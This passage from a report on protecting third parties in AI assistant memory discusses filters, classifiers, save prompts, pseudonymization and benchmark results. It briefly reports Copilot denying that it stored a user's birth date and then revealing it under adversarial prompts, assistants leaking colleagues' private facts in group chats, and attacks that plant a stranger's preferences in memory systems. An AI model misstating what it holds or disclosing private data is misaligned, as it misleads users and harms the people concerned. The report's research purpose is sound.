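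Zep is more restrictive. The company has trained its extraction model on three patterns: leave out a topic, keep only a topic, or keep one topic while leaving out another. In the last pattern, a fact that belongs to both topics is left out, so a developer who wrote "keep only facts about family, but leave out facts about health" would lose Leo's allergy. Zep also tells developers to describe topics rather than use particular names, so the model hasn't been trained to follow an instruction like "save nothing about Tom". "Facts about people other than the user" might work as a topic, but none of Zep's examples resembles it, and a developer would have to test it.

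A model told to extract information about the user can easily store facts about other people. In LangMem's documentation, LangChain's *How to Extract Semantic Memories* includes a sample instruction to extract "all user information and events". The user then mentions two colleagues, Alice and Bob. By the end of the example, the store holds four facts, all about Alice or Bob.

The general weakness of this approach is that one model call both interprets the conversation and enforces the rule. If the model mistakes Leo's symptoms for Maya's, it will also apply the rule for Maya. The developer sees only the resulting entries, so they cannot tell which step failed.

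A **separate classifier**, which can be a second model or a second call to the same one, receives each proposed entry and returns its subjects, its labels and a filtering decision. LangMem makes this fairly easy because one of its two functions returns proposed memories to the developer's program without saving them, so the developer can run the classifier first. The other function writes straight to the store.

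The classifier must see the original messages as well as the proposed entry. If the first model has already turned "my son can't concentrate" into "User has trouble concentrating", nothing in the entry reveals the mistake. *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of how errors travel through an AI agent's memory, gives a reason to catch such mistakes early. It planted false values in a memory store, and 80% were still there at the end of the dialogue. When the agent then answered wrongly, it cited the false record 97% of the time. When asked to find the fault without further feedback, the model reported no fault in two thirds of the cases. The experiment covered only 20 scenes and one mid-sized model, and it looked at distorted facts in general. But a fact filed under the wrong person is also a distortion, and it would look just as plausible later.

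This requires an extra model call for each batch of proposed entries, but it gives the developer a separate component whose error rate can be tested. Any log of its decisions should record only labels and counts, because a log of dropped facts would itself record Tom's depression.

The third option is a **structured store**, where developers decide in advance what can be recorded about a person. A record for a third party might have fields for relation, dietary limits, preferred way of communicating and next visit, but none for diagnoses. Zep supports this with custom types of up to ten fields each. Developers can also specify which kinds of thing a relationship may connect. In Zep's sample, the relationship "dietary preference" can start only from the user. Ana's vegetarianism doesn't fit, so a developer who copied the sample would have to allow the relationship to start from other people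 too.

By default, Zep does not enforce these types and stores facts that match none of them under a generic label. Developers can turn on strict mode to drop whatever does not match, but Zep's built-in types are still allowed unless developers disable them separately. If a developer has configured no relationship types, strict mode does not limit relationships.

Free text is the bigger gap, because a record with no field for illness could still contain a sentence that mentions one. In Zep's sample output, each stored relationship includes a sentence in ordinary language beside its fields, and each person or thing can have a written summary. Google's Memory Bank, a service for developers, also extracts ordinary-language memories alongside the fixed profile unless the developer turns them off, according to Google Cloud's *Memory Profiles*. LangMem's sample format has three short parts plus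 an optional "context" field, which can hold anything. Fields with a closed list of values are safer, since a dietary field with ten set options, such as "vegetarian", cannot store "no wine, she's expecting".

Closed fields work well for planning meals and visits, which need the same few facts every time, but poorly for conflict advice, where the useful record is something like "Tom agreed on 3 February to decide by the end of the month". For an assistant that has to do both, a classifier seems the best place to apply the rule, with closed fields for the facts that fit them and an extraction prompt to reduce bad proposals. This is a judgment based on how the three methods work, as there appears to be no published comparison of them.

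### How well models keep track of people

How well a classifier works depends on the model that runs it, and *IDP-Bench* comes closest to testing whether a model can name everyone a piece of information concerns. Hussain and colleagues had a language model write 97 short scenarios in which someone is about to share data that also involves other people, such as a group photo, a contact list or meeting notes. They asked eight open models (six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two of Meta's Llama 3.1) nine questions about each scenario, with each question worded five ways. Two of the tested models also graded the answers.

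Six of the eight models scored above 90% at recognizing that the data belonged to several people, but the right answer was "yes" in every scenario, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The models did worse at identifying who else the data concerned besides its main subject. Seven scored below 74%, and the larger Llama scored about 80%. No model scored above 76% at choosing the category of information from a list, a task close to assigning a sensitivity label.

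Many of the wrong answers were partly right. The largest Qwen model listed the other people fully correctly 61% to 64% of the time, depending on the grader, and partly correctly another 33% to 36%. If a filter uses such a list, an extra name may lead to an unnecessary question to the user, while a missing name leaves that person unprotected. Larger models were not reliably better, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen beat the 72-billion-parameter one on this question. The number of people in a scenario made almost no difference.

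All eight models come from 2024 and are far less capable than those that run commercial assistants in late 2026. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 17 additional scenarios for the study but was not tested. The scores are therefore a warning to builders who want to run a small open model on a user's device, but a poor guide to what current frontier models can do.

In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a related task. They generated 562 workplace group chats in which an assistant speaks for one employee and has notes about that employee's private life, for example a health condition. A colleague asks the assistant something routine, such as who can take the weekend shift. GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 49% of the chats, Gemini in 39%, and the smaller open models in 58% to 69%.

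To find out why, the researchers took 200 of the chats and asked the models four simpler questions: who is in the conversation, who already knows the private fact, whether a particular person may hear it, and whether the whole group may. They attributed each leak to the easiest question that the model got wrong. The Llama models leaked mostly because they lost track of who was who. Among the Qwen3 models, which reason before they answer, the larger ones made far fewer of these errors. In most of the leaks from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the model either misjudged what the group was allowed to hear or answered all four questions correctly and still leaked the fact.

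So stronger models can probably tell named people apart well enough for a filter. The evidence is indirect, since everyone in these chats has a name and speaks for themselves, whereas Tom appears in Maya's conversations mostly as "he". *MuPPET* also measures what assistants disclose, not what they save. But even the strongest models still leak, which is a reason to filter facts before they reach memory, because a model can understand that a stored fact is private and still reveal it.

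The same study offers some support for working in explicit steps. One defense, PrivacyChecker, makes the model break its privacy decision into parts before it answers. It cut GPT-5.5's leaks from 49% to 13%, while the share of useful answers fell from 82% to 72%. A strict general instruction to protect privacy cut leaks further, to 9%, but only 66% of answers were useful. In the open models, PrivacyChecker prevented clearly more leaks than the strict instruction. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, PrivacyChecker cut leaks from 65% to 31%, while the instruction cut them only to 51%.

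Memory software also introduces errors. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested leading memory systems on conversations among several people, with questions whose answers depend on who is asking. The best system averaged 46.0%, and a simple keyword search matched or beat most of the others. The questions also covered changes over time and ambiguous terms, so confusion about people explains only part of the low score.

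People who share a name are a problem even when the extraction is right. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, built a test in which a user starts a message such as "the standup with Alex is at" and the memory system has to supply the time. The first name fitted more than one person in 223 of the 1,200 requests, and the wrong person's fact reached the model's prompt in 145 of those. In 94 of the 145, the system ranked the right fact first but put the namesake's fact in a later slot.

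Their remedy scores each candidate by whether the person is taking part in the conversation, how closely stored records connect that person to the participants, and, with less weight, how recently the person was mentioned. This reduced the mix-ups in the constructed test but could not separate speakers with identical names in a public collection of dialogues. It would also help Maya less than it helps someone drafting a message to Alex, because Tom is not taking part when she chats with her assistant about him, so the most direct clue is missing. A simpler rule retrieves only facts about the people in the conversation, which removes the confusion but can discard useful facts about everyone else.

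### How mistakes show up

The error users are most likely to notice is another person's condition saved as their own. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from May 2026, describes a parent who asks a chatbot about ADHD symptoms in a child. When the parent asks for productivity advice weeks later, the chatbot tailors it to attention difficulties it attributes to the parent. The article offers this as an illustration and does not name anyone it happened to. It also repeats a hypothetical case from Google, in which software finds hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and infers that he loves golf, when he only goes there for his son.

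This mistake defeats a third-party filter. Because the entry says "User has ADHD", the filter applies the rules for the user's own facts, and the child's health information stays in the store under the wrong name. A likely cause is that software treats the user as the subject unless the text clearly names someone else. Shared accounts produce similar confusion. In another of the article's examples, one person polishes a résumé and the next person on the account gets tips for a job search. Attackers can exploit the weakness too. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems and showed that software can save a stranger's preferences as its own user's.

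A builder can test for these errors with pairs of messages, such as "I can't concentrate" and "my son can't concentrate", by comparing the memory entries they produce. If the subject is unclear, as in "What helps with trouble concentrating?", it is safest to store nothing.

Facts about two people cause failures that are harder to notice. LangMem's sample format splits each fact into a subject, a predicate and an object. In "Alice mentors Bob", Bob is the object, so a filter that checks only the subject field will miss him. Maya's store has the same problem with "Maya is covering for Tom during his treatment". If she later deletes everything filed under Tom, that entry remains, and the assistant may mention the treatment when she asks about her workload. Rewriting the fact to keep only her part, as "Maya has extra work until May", prevents this.

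The filter needs to check whether a person is real and whether the fact belongs to their public role, because users also discuss public figures and fictional characters. For example, one ChatGPT memory published by Dash and colleagues says that the user is exploring an idea of Schopenhauer's. A filter that treats every name as a third party might drop that memory. It might also make the assistant forget that the detective in a user's novel drinks, or interrupt the user to ask permission to remember a fact about Hamlet. A mayor's vote on a bus lane can pass, but if the mayor is the user's neighbor, his marital troubles should go through the same checks as anyone else's. Fiction is harder, because people put their former partners into stories. When the software can't tell whether a character is based on a real person, it can keep the details inside the writing project and out of general memory.

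In the last failure, the filter works, but the next rewrite of a summary brings Tom's depression back from the old chats. Zep's *Customizing context* shows separate settings for extraction and for user summaries, so restricting one may not restrict the other. Dash and colleagues suggest that existing memories may also shape later ones, because they found that the wording of memories overlapped more with a user's history when they added memories from earlier conversations to the comparison. An entry that slips through the filter can therefore affect several others.

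To prevent this, the builder can mark the messages a dropped fact came from so that the summarizer skips them. The builder then doesn't need to keep a list of forbidden facts. A simple test is to plant an invented fact about a colleague, check that the filter drops it, run the summarizer several times and search the result for any trace of it, including paraphrases.

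## Asking the user before saving

When the filter holds a fact, the software needs a save prompt, which asks the user whether to store it. Suppose Maya types only, "My sister's pregnant. What can she eat on the 14th?" Nothing in that message shows that the pregnancy is a secret, so the filter would hold it as a sensitive fact instead of dropping it. Maya knows that her parents haven't heard about the pregnancy, so she can tell the assistant not to save it.

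### Five ways to ask

A builder has to decide how often the assistant should ask and what happens when the user ignores the question, as many users will. The table gives a default for each method and a wording that wouldn't reveal Ana's pregnancy to Maya's mother if she read it.

| Method | If Maya ignores it | Wording on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before each save | The assistant does not save the fact | "Keep a detail from this chat for later? Show / Keep / Don't keep" |
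| Ask once per person | The assistant saves nothing about that person | "Remember details about Ana in later chats? Choose / Not now" |
| Ask once per category | The category stays off | "Some kinds of detail stay out of memory. Review settings" |
| Review a batch later | The software deletes the held facts after a set time, such as two weeks | "Memory has details waiting for review. Open" |
| Save and notify | The fact stays in memory | "Memory updated. View" |

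Asking before each save gives Maya the most exact control but interrupts her most. Asking once per person is quicker, but Maya may agree for Ana because of the vegetarian meals, and her permission would also cover whatever Ana confides next month. A builder can prevent this by limiting permission for a person to ordinary facts. Asking by category has the same weakness as filtering by topic, because if Maya allows health facts so the assistant can remember Leo's allergy, it can also save that Tom has depression. Asking for permission to save "health facts about Leo" would avoid both problems.

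Batch review doesn't interrupt anyone mid-task, but the assistant can't use anything on the list until Maya opens it, and Ana's visit may be over by then. The list also collects the most sensitive facts about other people in one place, so the software should delete whatever Maya leaves unreviewed. If the assistant instead saves first and notifies Maya afterwards, the entry already exists when she sees the notice and her silence counts as a yes, so this isn't strictly a save prompt. It suits facts like Tom's preference for written proposals, where a mistake does little harm.

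The wordings leave out the topic because Ana's mother could learn nearly as much from "Save a health detail about Ana?" as from the fact itself. The pregnancy is already on the screen while the chat is open, so neutral wording matters most when the question appears elsewhere, such as on a lock screen or on the family tablet the next day. A name alone can also reveal something, for example if it belongs to a divorce lawyer, or to a violent partner who picks up the phone and learns that the user is keeping notes on him.

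### What current assistants ask

According to Anthropic, Claude's memory, as redesigned in August 2026, does not store sensitive topics such as health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity by default. The first time Claude declines to save a memory for this reason, a notice appears in the chat, and the user can turn on a setting called "Include sensitive topics in memory". Claude then saves such topics only from that point on. Each time it does, a notice appears above the message box so the user can review what it saved or change the setting. Older versions of the mobile app can't show this notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive topics there. If the user declines the notice or later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has already saved.

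Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks, and it tells the user when this rule prevents it from saving something. If the rule also covers information about other people, it protects them from careless users, but it could frustrate someone who wants to record a violent partner's conviction or track a parent's visa application.

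The setting sorts facts by topic. Claude remembers "the people and places in your work and life" by default, so it wouldn't ask Maya before saving facts about Tom's working habits or a quarrel between two colleagues. Anthropic refers to "your health" without specifying whether a sister's health counts. The company's example of a useful sensitive fact, in its announcement, is the user's own gluten allergy, which Claude can take into account in weekly meal plans. If Maya turned the setting on for a reason like that, Claude would presumably also save facts about Ana's pregnancy and Tom's depression, with a notice after each save.

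OpenAI doesn't describe ChatGPT asking users before it saves something. Users can correct or delete memories afterwards, and a list of sources may appear under a reply that used personal context, though the list may be incomplete. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, and recommends temporary chats, which never create memories. A temporary chat helps only if Maya knows before she starts typing that she will mention the pregnancy. Zaman and Hoque also see a mismatch between OpenAI's documentation, which presents the older saved memories as something the user directs, and their own data, in which users rarely made explicit requests.

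Gemini works similarly. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize its answers when Memory is on, and users can edit a summary or delete the chat afterwards. Google offers graded permissions for actions that Gemini takes on a user's behalf: "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". Google describes no such choices for memory, but a builder could offer similar ones for saving facts about other people.

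Microsoft says on one help page that when Copilot comes across information that seems important, it asks the user whether to save it. But on another page, updated in February 2026, Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot saves key information automatically. The two pages may describe different versions of Copilot. None of the other three companies describes asking the user about each memory before saving it.

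For personal accounts, Microsoft describes only how users can review and delete memories after Copilot saves them. It suggests that users ask Copilot, "What do you know about me?", but the answer may be incomplete. Microsoft also says that Copilot does not remember demographic or other sensitive data. In *FORGETMENOT*, however, Copilot denied storing a user's birth date when the auditors asked for it directly, then disclosed it in response to adversarial prompts.

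Imports can bypass all these questions. Google's *Make the switch* explains how users can ask their old assistant to summarize what it has stored and paste the summary into Gemini. Gemini then has facts such as a sibling's name. Maya could transfer years of notes about her family and colleagues in one paste. A builder who offers this feature should apply the same filter to imported facts as to new ones.

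### How many questions users would get

Garimella's audit of ChatGPT memories found 703 entries that identified someone other than the user, from 205 users. Asking before saving each one would have meant an average of roughly 3.4 questions per affected user over however long those memories took to build up, which most people could put up with.

False alarms would add many more questions. If a detector caught all 703 third-party entries but also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 11,409, users would get about 570 needless questions, and only 55% of all questions would be warranted. That share would be 86% with a false alarm rate of 1%, and 38% with a rate of 10%. Every question shown to the 561 users with no third-party entries would be needless.

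Asking only about sensitive facts doesn't solve this by itself. About 35% of all entries in the audit recorded something more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. If the same share applied to the third-party entries, about 246 of them would warrant a question. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of all other entries would add about 593 needless questions, and the share of questions that were warranted would fall to 29%. The rarer the facts a detector looks for, the more its false alarms outnumber its correct ones. A builder who limits questions to fewer kinds of facts therefore also has to lower the false alarm rate.

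Many users would differ widely from these averages. Someone who manages an ill parent's care would get far more than three or four questions. The total also depends on how readily the assistant proposes memories. In the histories that Dash and colleagues studied, about one in eleven user messages (2,050 of 22,971) led to a memory. An assistant that tried to save something from every message would have to ask much more often.

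### When a question is worth the interruption

A builder can treat the decision as a comparison of costs: ask when the expected cost of a wrong automatic choice is higher than the cost of interrupting the user. Let *p* be the probability that saving the fact is right, *S* the cost of wrongly saving it, *D* the cost of wrongly dropping it and *C* the cost of one interruption. Then:

- expected cost of saving automatically = (1 − *p*) × *S*
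- expected cost of dropping automatically = *p* × *D*
- ask if the smaller of these two costs is greater than *C*

The numbers below are invented, with the burden of one interruption set at 1. The friend who uses a wheelchair is the example from the filter. The software has no information that Ana's pregnancy is a secret.

| Fact | *p* | *S* | *D* | Expected cost of saving | Expected cost of dropping | Decision |
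|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is vegetarian | 0.98 | 3 | 3 | 0.06 | 2.94 | Save |
| Tom is in treatment for depression | 0.05 | 20 | 2 | 19 | 0.1 | Drop |
| A friend uses a wheelchair | 0.9 | 15 | 8 | 1.5 | 7.2 | Ask |
| Ana is pregnant | 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 12 | 1.6 | Ask |

Tom's depression and the pregnancy are the most sensitive facts in the table, but the depression doesn't justify asking the user whether to save it, because almost nothing is lost by dropping it. *S* has to include the harm to Tom as well as to Maya. *C* also changes with the situation, since the fifth question of an afternoon is more annoying than the first, and any question is unwelcome when the user is typing in distress.

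The rule assumes that the user's answer is always right, so the case for save prompts depends on how carefully people answer them. If people answered so hastily that asking removed only half of the expected loss, the benefit would fall to 0.75 for the wheelchair and 0.8 for the pregnancy, and neither question would be worth asking.

### Whether people read the question

Some users want to be asked. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, mostly young students, with ChatGPT's memory as the main example. One participant wanted the system to generate each memory and then let them decide whether to add it. Another wanted a warning icon and a chance to accept or refuse when new information conflicted with old. The researchers propose a "review and commit" step, in which a new memory stays pending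 until the user approves, edits or rejects it.

Many participants in the study misunderstood how memory works. Some thought it lasted only as long as a single chat window, and people who believe this have no reason to look for stored facts about their relatives. A save prompt would at least show them that the assistant stores information. Batch review looks less promising, since one participant had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. Participants worried mostly about their own data, such as bank statements and unpublished papers, so the interviews are little help in predicting how people would respond if asked whether to save a fact about a sister.

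Zhang and colleagues also warn that more control means more mental effort and can lead to privacy fatigue, where people grow tired of privacy decisions and stop making them carefully. Research on older dialogs supports this. *Trained to Accept?* (Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, 2010) tested variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it, apparently out of habit. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Bonnie Anderson and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans to study reactions to repeated security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing, but less so when the warning's appearance changed. Neither study involved assistant memory, but a save prompt that looks the same every time would probably lose people's attention too.

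A well-designed prompt can make people more careful with other people's data, at least the first time they see it. In *Exploring interdependent privacy*, Franz and Benlian (2022) asked 330 Instagram users in the EU to imagine that the app wanted access to their address book. One group saw Instagram's normal request. The other saw a version that listed the data involved, including contacts' phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and had to tick a box confirming that those contacts had agreed. In the first group, 18.7% chose to share their contacts, compared with 7.9% in the second. The paper's figure of a 62% lower likelihood is the fall in the odds (the ratio of people who shared to people who refused). The proportion who shared fell by 58%.

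The researchers found that the prompt worked partly through the three steps in Kamleitner and Mitchell's framework (realizing, recognizing and respecting), which suggests that it made people think about their contacts. But the prompt also added a step and required a confirmation that few people could honestly give, so some participants may have refused only because sharing had become harder. Participants saw the prompt once, in an imaginary situation, so the experiment can't show whether it would still work the tenth time someone saw it.

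This finding conflicts with the need for discreet wording in a memory prompt. The Instagram prompt named the data and drew attention to the people it belonged to, but a question about Ana must avoid doing that on a shared screen. A builder can split the question into two steps. The first message is neutral. When Maya taps "Show", she sees the exact sentence the assistant proposes to save, with a line such as "This is about Ana. Would she mind?" The "Keep" button should appear only in the second step, so that Maya can't approve an entry she hasn't seen.

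### Rewording the message before sending it

By the time a save prompt appears, the provider already has the message. Dash and colleagues designed a tool called Attribution Shield that acts before the user sends it. The tool predicts what ChatGPT would remember from the message, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a rewording that asks for the same help without linking the information to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

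To build it, the researchers had GPT-4o identify personal data in users' messages and write rewordings. They then taught three open models to imitate both ChatGPT's memory and the rewordings. They fine-tuned one version of each model on about 87 examples from five users and gave another version ten examples in its prompt. Two of the researchers compared the predicted memories with the real ones and rated 78% of those from the fine-tuned version and 84% of those from the prompted version as highly similar.

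The researchers tested the rewordings on only about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that 94% of the fine-tuned version's rewordings, and all of the other version's, revealed less about the user than the originals. The researchers' own ratings were similar. They also found that ChatGPT's answers remained as useful in 87% of cases for the fine-tuned version and 91% for the other. GPT-4o may have favored the rewordings' style, because it had also written the rewordings that the models learned from. The tests didn't examine whether people would heed the warnings or accept the suggestions.

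The tests also covered only information about the users themselves. The method should suit some questions about third parties, since Maya could ask "What can a pregnant vegetarian eat at a family dinner?" and get her menu without mentioning Ana. It also protects Ana from systems that rebuild their summaries from old chats, because the chat never links the pregnancy to her. But the assistant doesn't learn that Ana is vegetarian either, so Maya has to repeat it before the next visit. A version for third parties would have to reword only the sensitive part.

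Warnings could be more frequent than save prompts. GPT-4o found personal data in at least 12,784 of the 22,971 messages, so a tool that warned about each one would interrupt users more than half the time. To avoid this, it would need to warn only when it predicted that a message would lead to a sensitive memory. The models also have 20 to 32 billion parameters, too many for most phones, and the researchers ran them on their institute's servers. Most users would have to send the original message to whoever ran the tool, so another company would learn about Ana.

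### The permission Ana never gave

Even if Maya thinks carefully before agreeing, her agreement is not consent from Ana or Tom. According to Google's notice, where European or UK law applies, Google relies on the user's consent for Gemini's Memory, but on legitimate interests when it processes data about other people to respond to a request, such as summarizing an email from a named contact. A provider that recorded Maya's answer as Tom's permission would be wrong, and would still have its legal duties to him.

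Users also may not protect other people's interests. Franz and Benlian cite earlier research in which people showed less consideration for their peers' privacy than for their own.

The argument for asking Maya is that she can judge things the software can't. She knows whether Tom told her about his treatment or she guessed, whether Ana would laugh or be furious, and whether her parents use the same tablet. She can also ask Ana, which no classifier can do. Ana would probably rather have her sister decide than a company she has never dealt with.

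How much that judgment protects third parties depends on what the software would do without it. If the assistant would otherwise save the fact automatically, asking Maya can only help Ana, because Maya may say no. But if the assistant would otherwise drop the fact, each yes adds something to memory. Asking could therefore make ChatGPT, which saves most memories without asking, more protective of third parties, while the notice inviting Claude's users to turn on sensitive topics may make Claude less protective.

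## Replacing names with pseudonyms

An entry that passes the filter, or that Maya agrees to keep, may still contain Ana's name. Anyone who gets into the memory store, such as a hacker or an employee of the provider, can then find every entry that names her with one search. To make this harder, the software can replace her name with a pseudonym before it saves the entry.

### Four ways to treat a name

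Suppose the filter lets through "Ana is vegetarian and visits on 14 March." The software can hide her name in four ways:

| Treatment | What the store contains | What Maya reads later |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "[removed] is vegetarian and visits on 14 March" | An answer about an unknown guest |
| Untyped mask | "MASK_1 is vegetarian and visits on 14 March" | An answer about Ana |
| Typed placeholder | "SISTER_1 is vegetarian and visits on 14 March" | An answer about Ana |
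| Bare role | "The user's sister is vegetarian and visits on 14 March" | An answer about "your sister" |

If names are deleted, the model can't tell whether a vegetarian guest and a guest who dislikes mushrooms are the same person. An untyped mask keeps people distinct, but "Maya is worried about MASK_2" doesn't show whether MASK_2 is a person, a company or a disease. A typed placeholder, such as PERSON_2, includes that information. Both kinds of stand-in need a mapping table, stored separately, that links each one to the original value so that the software can put the original back into the answer.

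If the memory stores only a role, such as "sister", it needs no table matching pseudonyms to names, because Maya knows who her sister is. However, the assistant can't write Ana's name on an invitation, and the role is ambiguous if Maya has two sisters.

Some tools use a realistic false name instead, for example replacing "Ana" with "Elena". The text then reads naturally, especially if the two names share traits such as gender and language, as *A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs* (Hou, Shang and colleagues, 2025) recommends. False names are riskier in a memory store than in a single chat. If the software fails to restore the original name, Maya reads about a guest called Elena whom she has never met, whereas she would recognize a leftover SISTER_1 as an error.

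### The reversible method step by step

Hou and colleagues divide pseudonymization into detecting private details, generating replacements and substituting them, and then run the same substitution backwards on the answer. An assistant with memory must also keep the mapping for later conversations. If Maya types "Ana's coming on the 14th, what should I cook?", the steps are:

1. Detect: a small model on her phone finds "Ana".
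2. Replace: the phone changes the message to "SISTER_1's coming on the 14th, what should I cook?"
3. Store the mapping: the phone records that SISTER_1 is Ana.
4. Process: the model in the cloud answers the changed message and saves "SISTER_1 visits on 14 March".
5. Restore: the phone turns "SISTER_1 might like a risotto" into "Ana might like a risotto".

According to *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), a single missed name defeats the safeguard, and the placeholders have to stay unchanged in the model's answer. If the model writes "your first sister" or translates SISTER_1 into Spanish, a simple search for the placeholder won't find it. To handle such cases, Serenari and Lee trained a second model to put the original names back in context (*Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services*, 2025).

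They also had three annotators read 866 real ChatGPT prompts and mark whether replacing each name would change the answer. The annotators judged that 363 of 591 people's names (61%) could be replaced without harm, but only 23 of 290 names of cities and countries (8%). A person's name probably matters mostly when the model has information about that person, such as an author. Hardly any model has information about Ana, so her name is easy to replace. The city she lives in is harder to replace, because Maya may want a restaurant near her.

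The results of Hou and colleagues suggest that answering a question entirely on the phone reduces accuracy more than replacing the names and sending it to a larger model in the cloud. On a reading-comprehension test, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 79.1 out of 100 with the original text and up to 76.6 after the researchers replaced the names of people, places and organizations. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is closer to what a phone can run, scored 58.6 with the original text. Replacing names reduced translation quality proportionally more, with the large model's score falling from 12.2 to at most 10.5 on a scale that measures overlap with human translations.

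### One person, one placeholder

A memory store must keep each placeholder tied to the same person for months, whereas a single chat needs it only until the answer comes back. For example, if SISTER_1 means Ana in March, it must still mean Ana in December. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) describes a tool that discards its mapping between names and placeholders at the end of each session. If a builder used this tool for long-term memory, the store would fill up with entries that nobody could match to a person.

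A lasting placeholder weakens Ana's privacy because it lets the provider collect everything about her in one place, even without her name. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) describes a tool that tries to prevent the provider from linking the same personal detail across conversations. An assistant can't fully prevent this linking and still remember Ana's diet from one dinner to the next. A builder can compromise by using separate placeholders for family and for work, so that a cousin who is also a colleague has two. The assistant then won't know that both refer to the same person, so it won't realize that a quarrel at the office may affect the family's Christmas.

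The mapping table also has to keep Maya's manager Tom apart from her brother-in-law Tom, and treat "Ana", "Annie" and "my sister" as one person. It therefore needs one row for each person, not one for each name:

| Placeholder | Name | Other ways Maya refers to them | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSON_1 | Ana | Annie, my sister | Sister |
| PERSON_2 | Tom | my boss | Manager |
| PERSON_3 | Tom | Tommy | Brother-in-law |

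When a message says only "Tom", the software has to work out from the context which Tom Maya means, and ask her if it can't. Once it has chosen correctly, the placeholder prevents later confusion, because the memory store no longer contains two people called Tom.

This table uses neutral labels such as PERSON_2 because relations change. MANAGER_1 would become misleading if Maya moved to another company. A neutral label also reveals less, but the phone then has to send the relation whenever the advice depends on it.

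### Who holds the mapping table

The choice of who holds the table decides whom Ana is protected from:

| Who holds it | Who can no longer read her name | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's phone | The provider, its contractors and anyone who steals their data | Maya and anyone using her unlocked phone |
| The provider, in a separate system | Staff without access to that system, and a thief who takes only the memory store | The provider, and anyone who can obtain both, such as a court |

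The first row holds only if the phone replaces the name before sending anything. Otherwise the provider receives the name with the message, and a placeholder in the memory store hides it only from later readers of that store. The provider's copy of the chat must also contain placeholders. Connected accounts can bypass this replacement, since an email from Ana that reaches the assistant through Gmail may never pass through the phone.

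Keeping the table on the phone also has practical drawbacks. If Maya loses the phone without a backup, her assistant can no longer match the pseudonyms in its memory to names. If she also uses a laptop, the two devices need to share the table, preferably encrypted so that the provider can't read it in transit. The facts usually remain subject to data protection law whether the table is on one device or both.

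A bare role may be the better choice for an assistant that runs entirely on the provider's servers. It keeps Ana's name out of the memory store without a mapping table, which the provider could consult anyway, and Maya can read the entry in her settings as stored. A mapping table is most useful when the phone replaces the names, or when users often ask for emails and invitations that need names.

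### How much placeholders cost: the MemPrivacy test

*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It describes a system from researchers at the Shanghai company MemTensor and the phone maker Honor. A model with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters runs on the user's device, finds private details and gives each a type and one of four sensitivity levels. The device replaces each detail with a typed placeholder such as EMAIL_1 and keeps the mapping in a local database so it can restore the values in later sessions. The user can choose which levels to protect.

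| Level | What it covers | Where some of Maya's facts would probably fall |
|---|---|---|
| PL1 | General preferences and habits, which stay as they are | Tom prefers written proposals |
| PL2 | Details that identify or locate someone | The names Ana, Tom and Leo |
| PL3 | Details that could cause serious harm if exposed, such as health or finances | Ana's pregnancy, Tom's depression, Leo's allergy |
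| PL4 | Secrets that give immediate access, such as passwords | Maya's banking password |

To train and test the system, Chen and colleagues generated conversations for 200 synthetic users, half in Chinese and half in English. They used 160 users for training and 40 for testing, and wrote 615 questions about the test users' conversations. They then ran three memory tools with different protections: LangMem, Mem0 and Memobase, which organizes memory around a user profile. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, managed the memories and answered the questions, and the later GPT-5.2 graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system protected levels PL2 to PL4:

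| Protection | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.37 | 68.62 | 38.62 |
| Typed placeholders | 64.07 | 67.89 | 37.89 |
| Untyped masks | 58.70 | 63.90 | 33.90 |
| Irreversible masking | 38.70 | 26.75 | 21.63 |
| Typed placeholders, with GPT-5.2 as the detector | 54.03 | 32.21 | 33.56 |

Typed placeholders lowered Mem0's accuracy by 0.73 percentage points, or four or five of the 615 questions. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. But accuracy fell in all three tools, and it fell again, by 0.71 to 1.60 points, on a second set of conversations with 20 users, so typed placeholders probably do reduce accuracy slightly. With untyped masks, Mem0 answered about 29 fewer questions correctly, which supports telling the model what kind of thing each placeholder stands for. The placeholders in the test mark types of data, so the results don't show whether SISTER_1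 works better than PERSON_1.

The results depended heavily on which model detected the private details. With GPT-5.2 as the detector, accuracy on Mem0 fell by more than half, although the placeholders worked the same way. GPT-5.2 scored 69 out of 100 at finding and labeling private details, compared with 86 for the best MemPrivacy model, and many of the details it flagged were wrong or mislabeled. It probably hid harmless text that the memory tool needed. The comparison favors the MemPrivacy models because they were trained on conversations from the same generator. On the second set, the gap was smaller, at 88 to 94.

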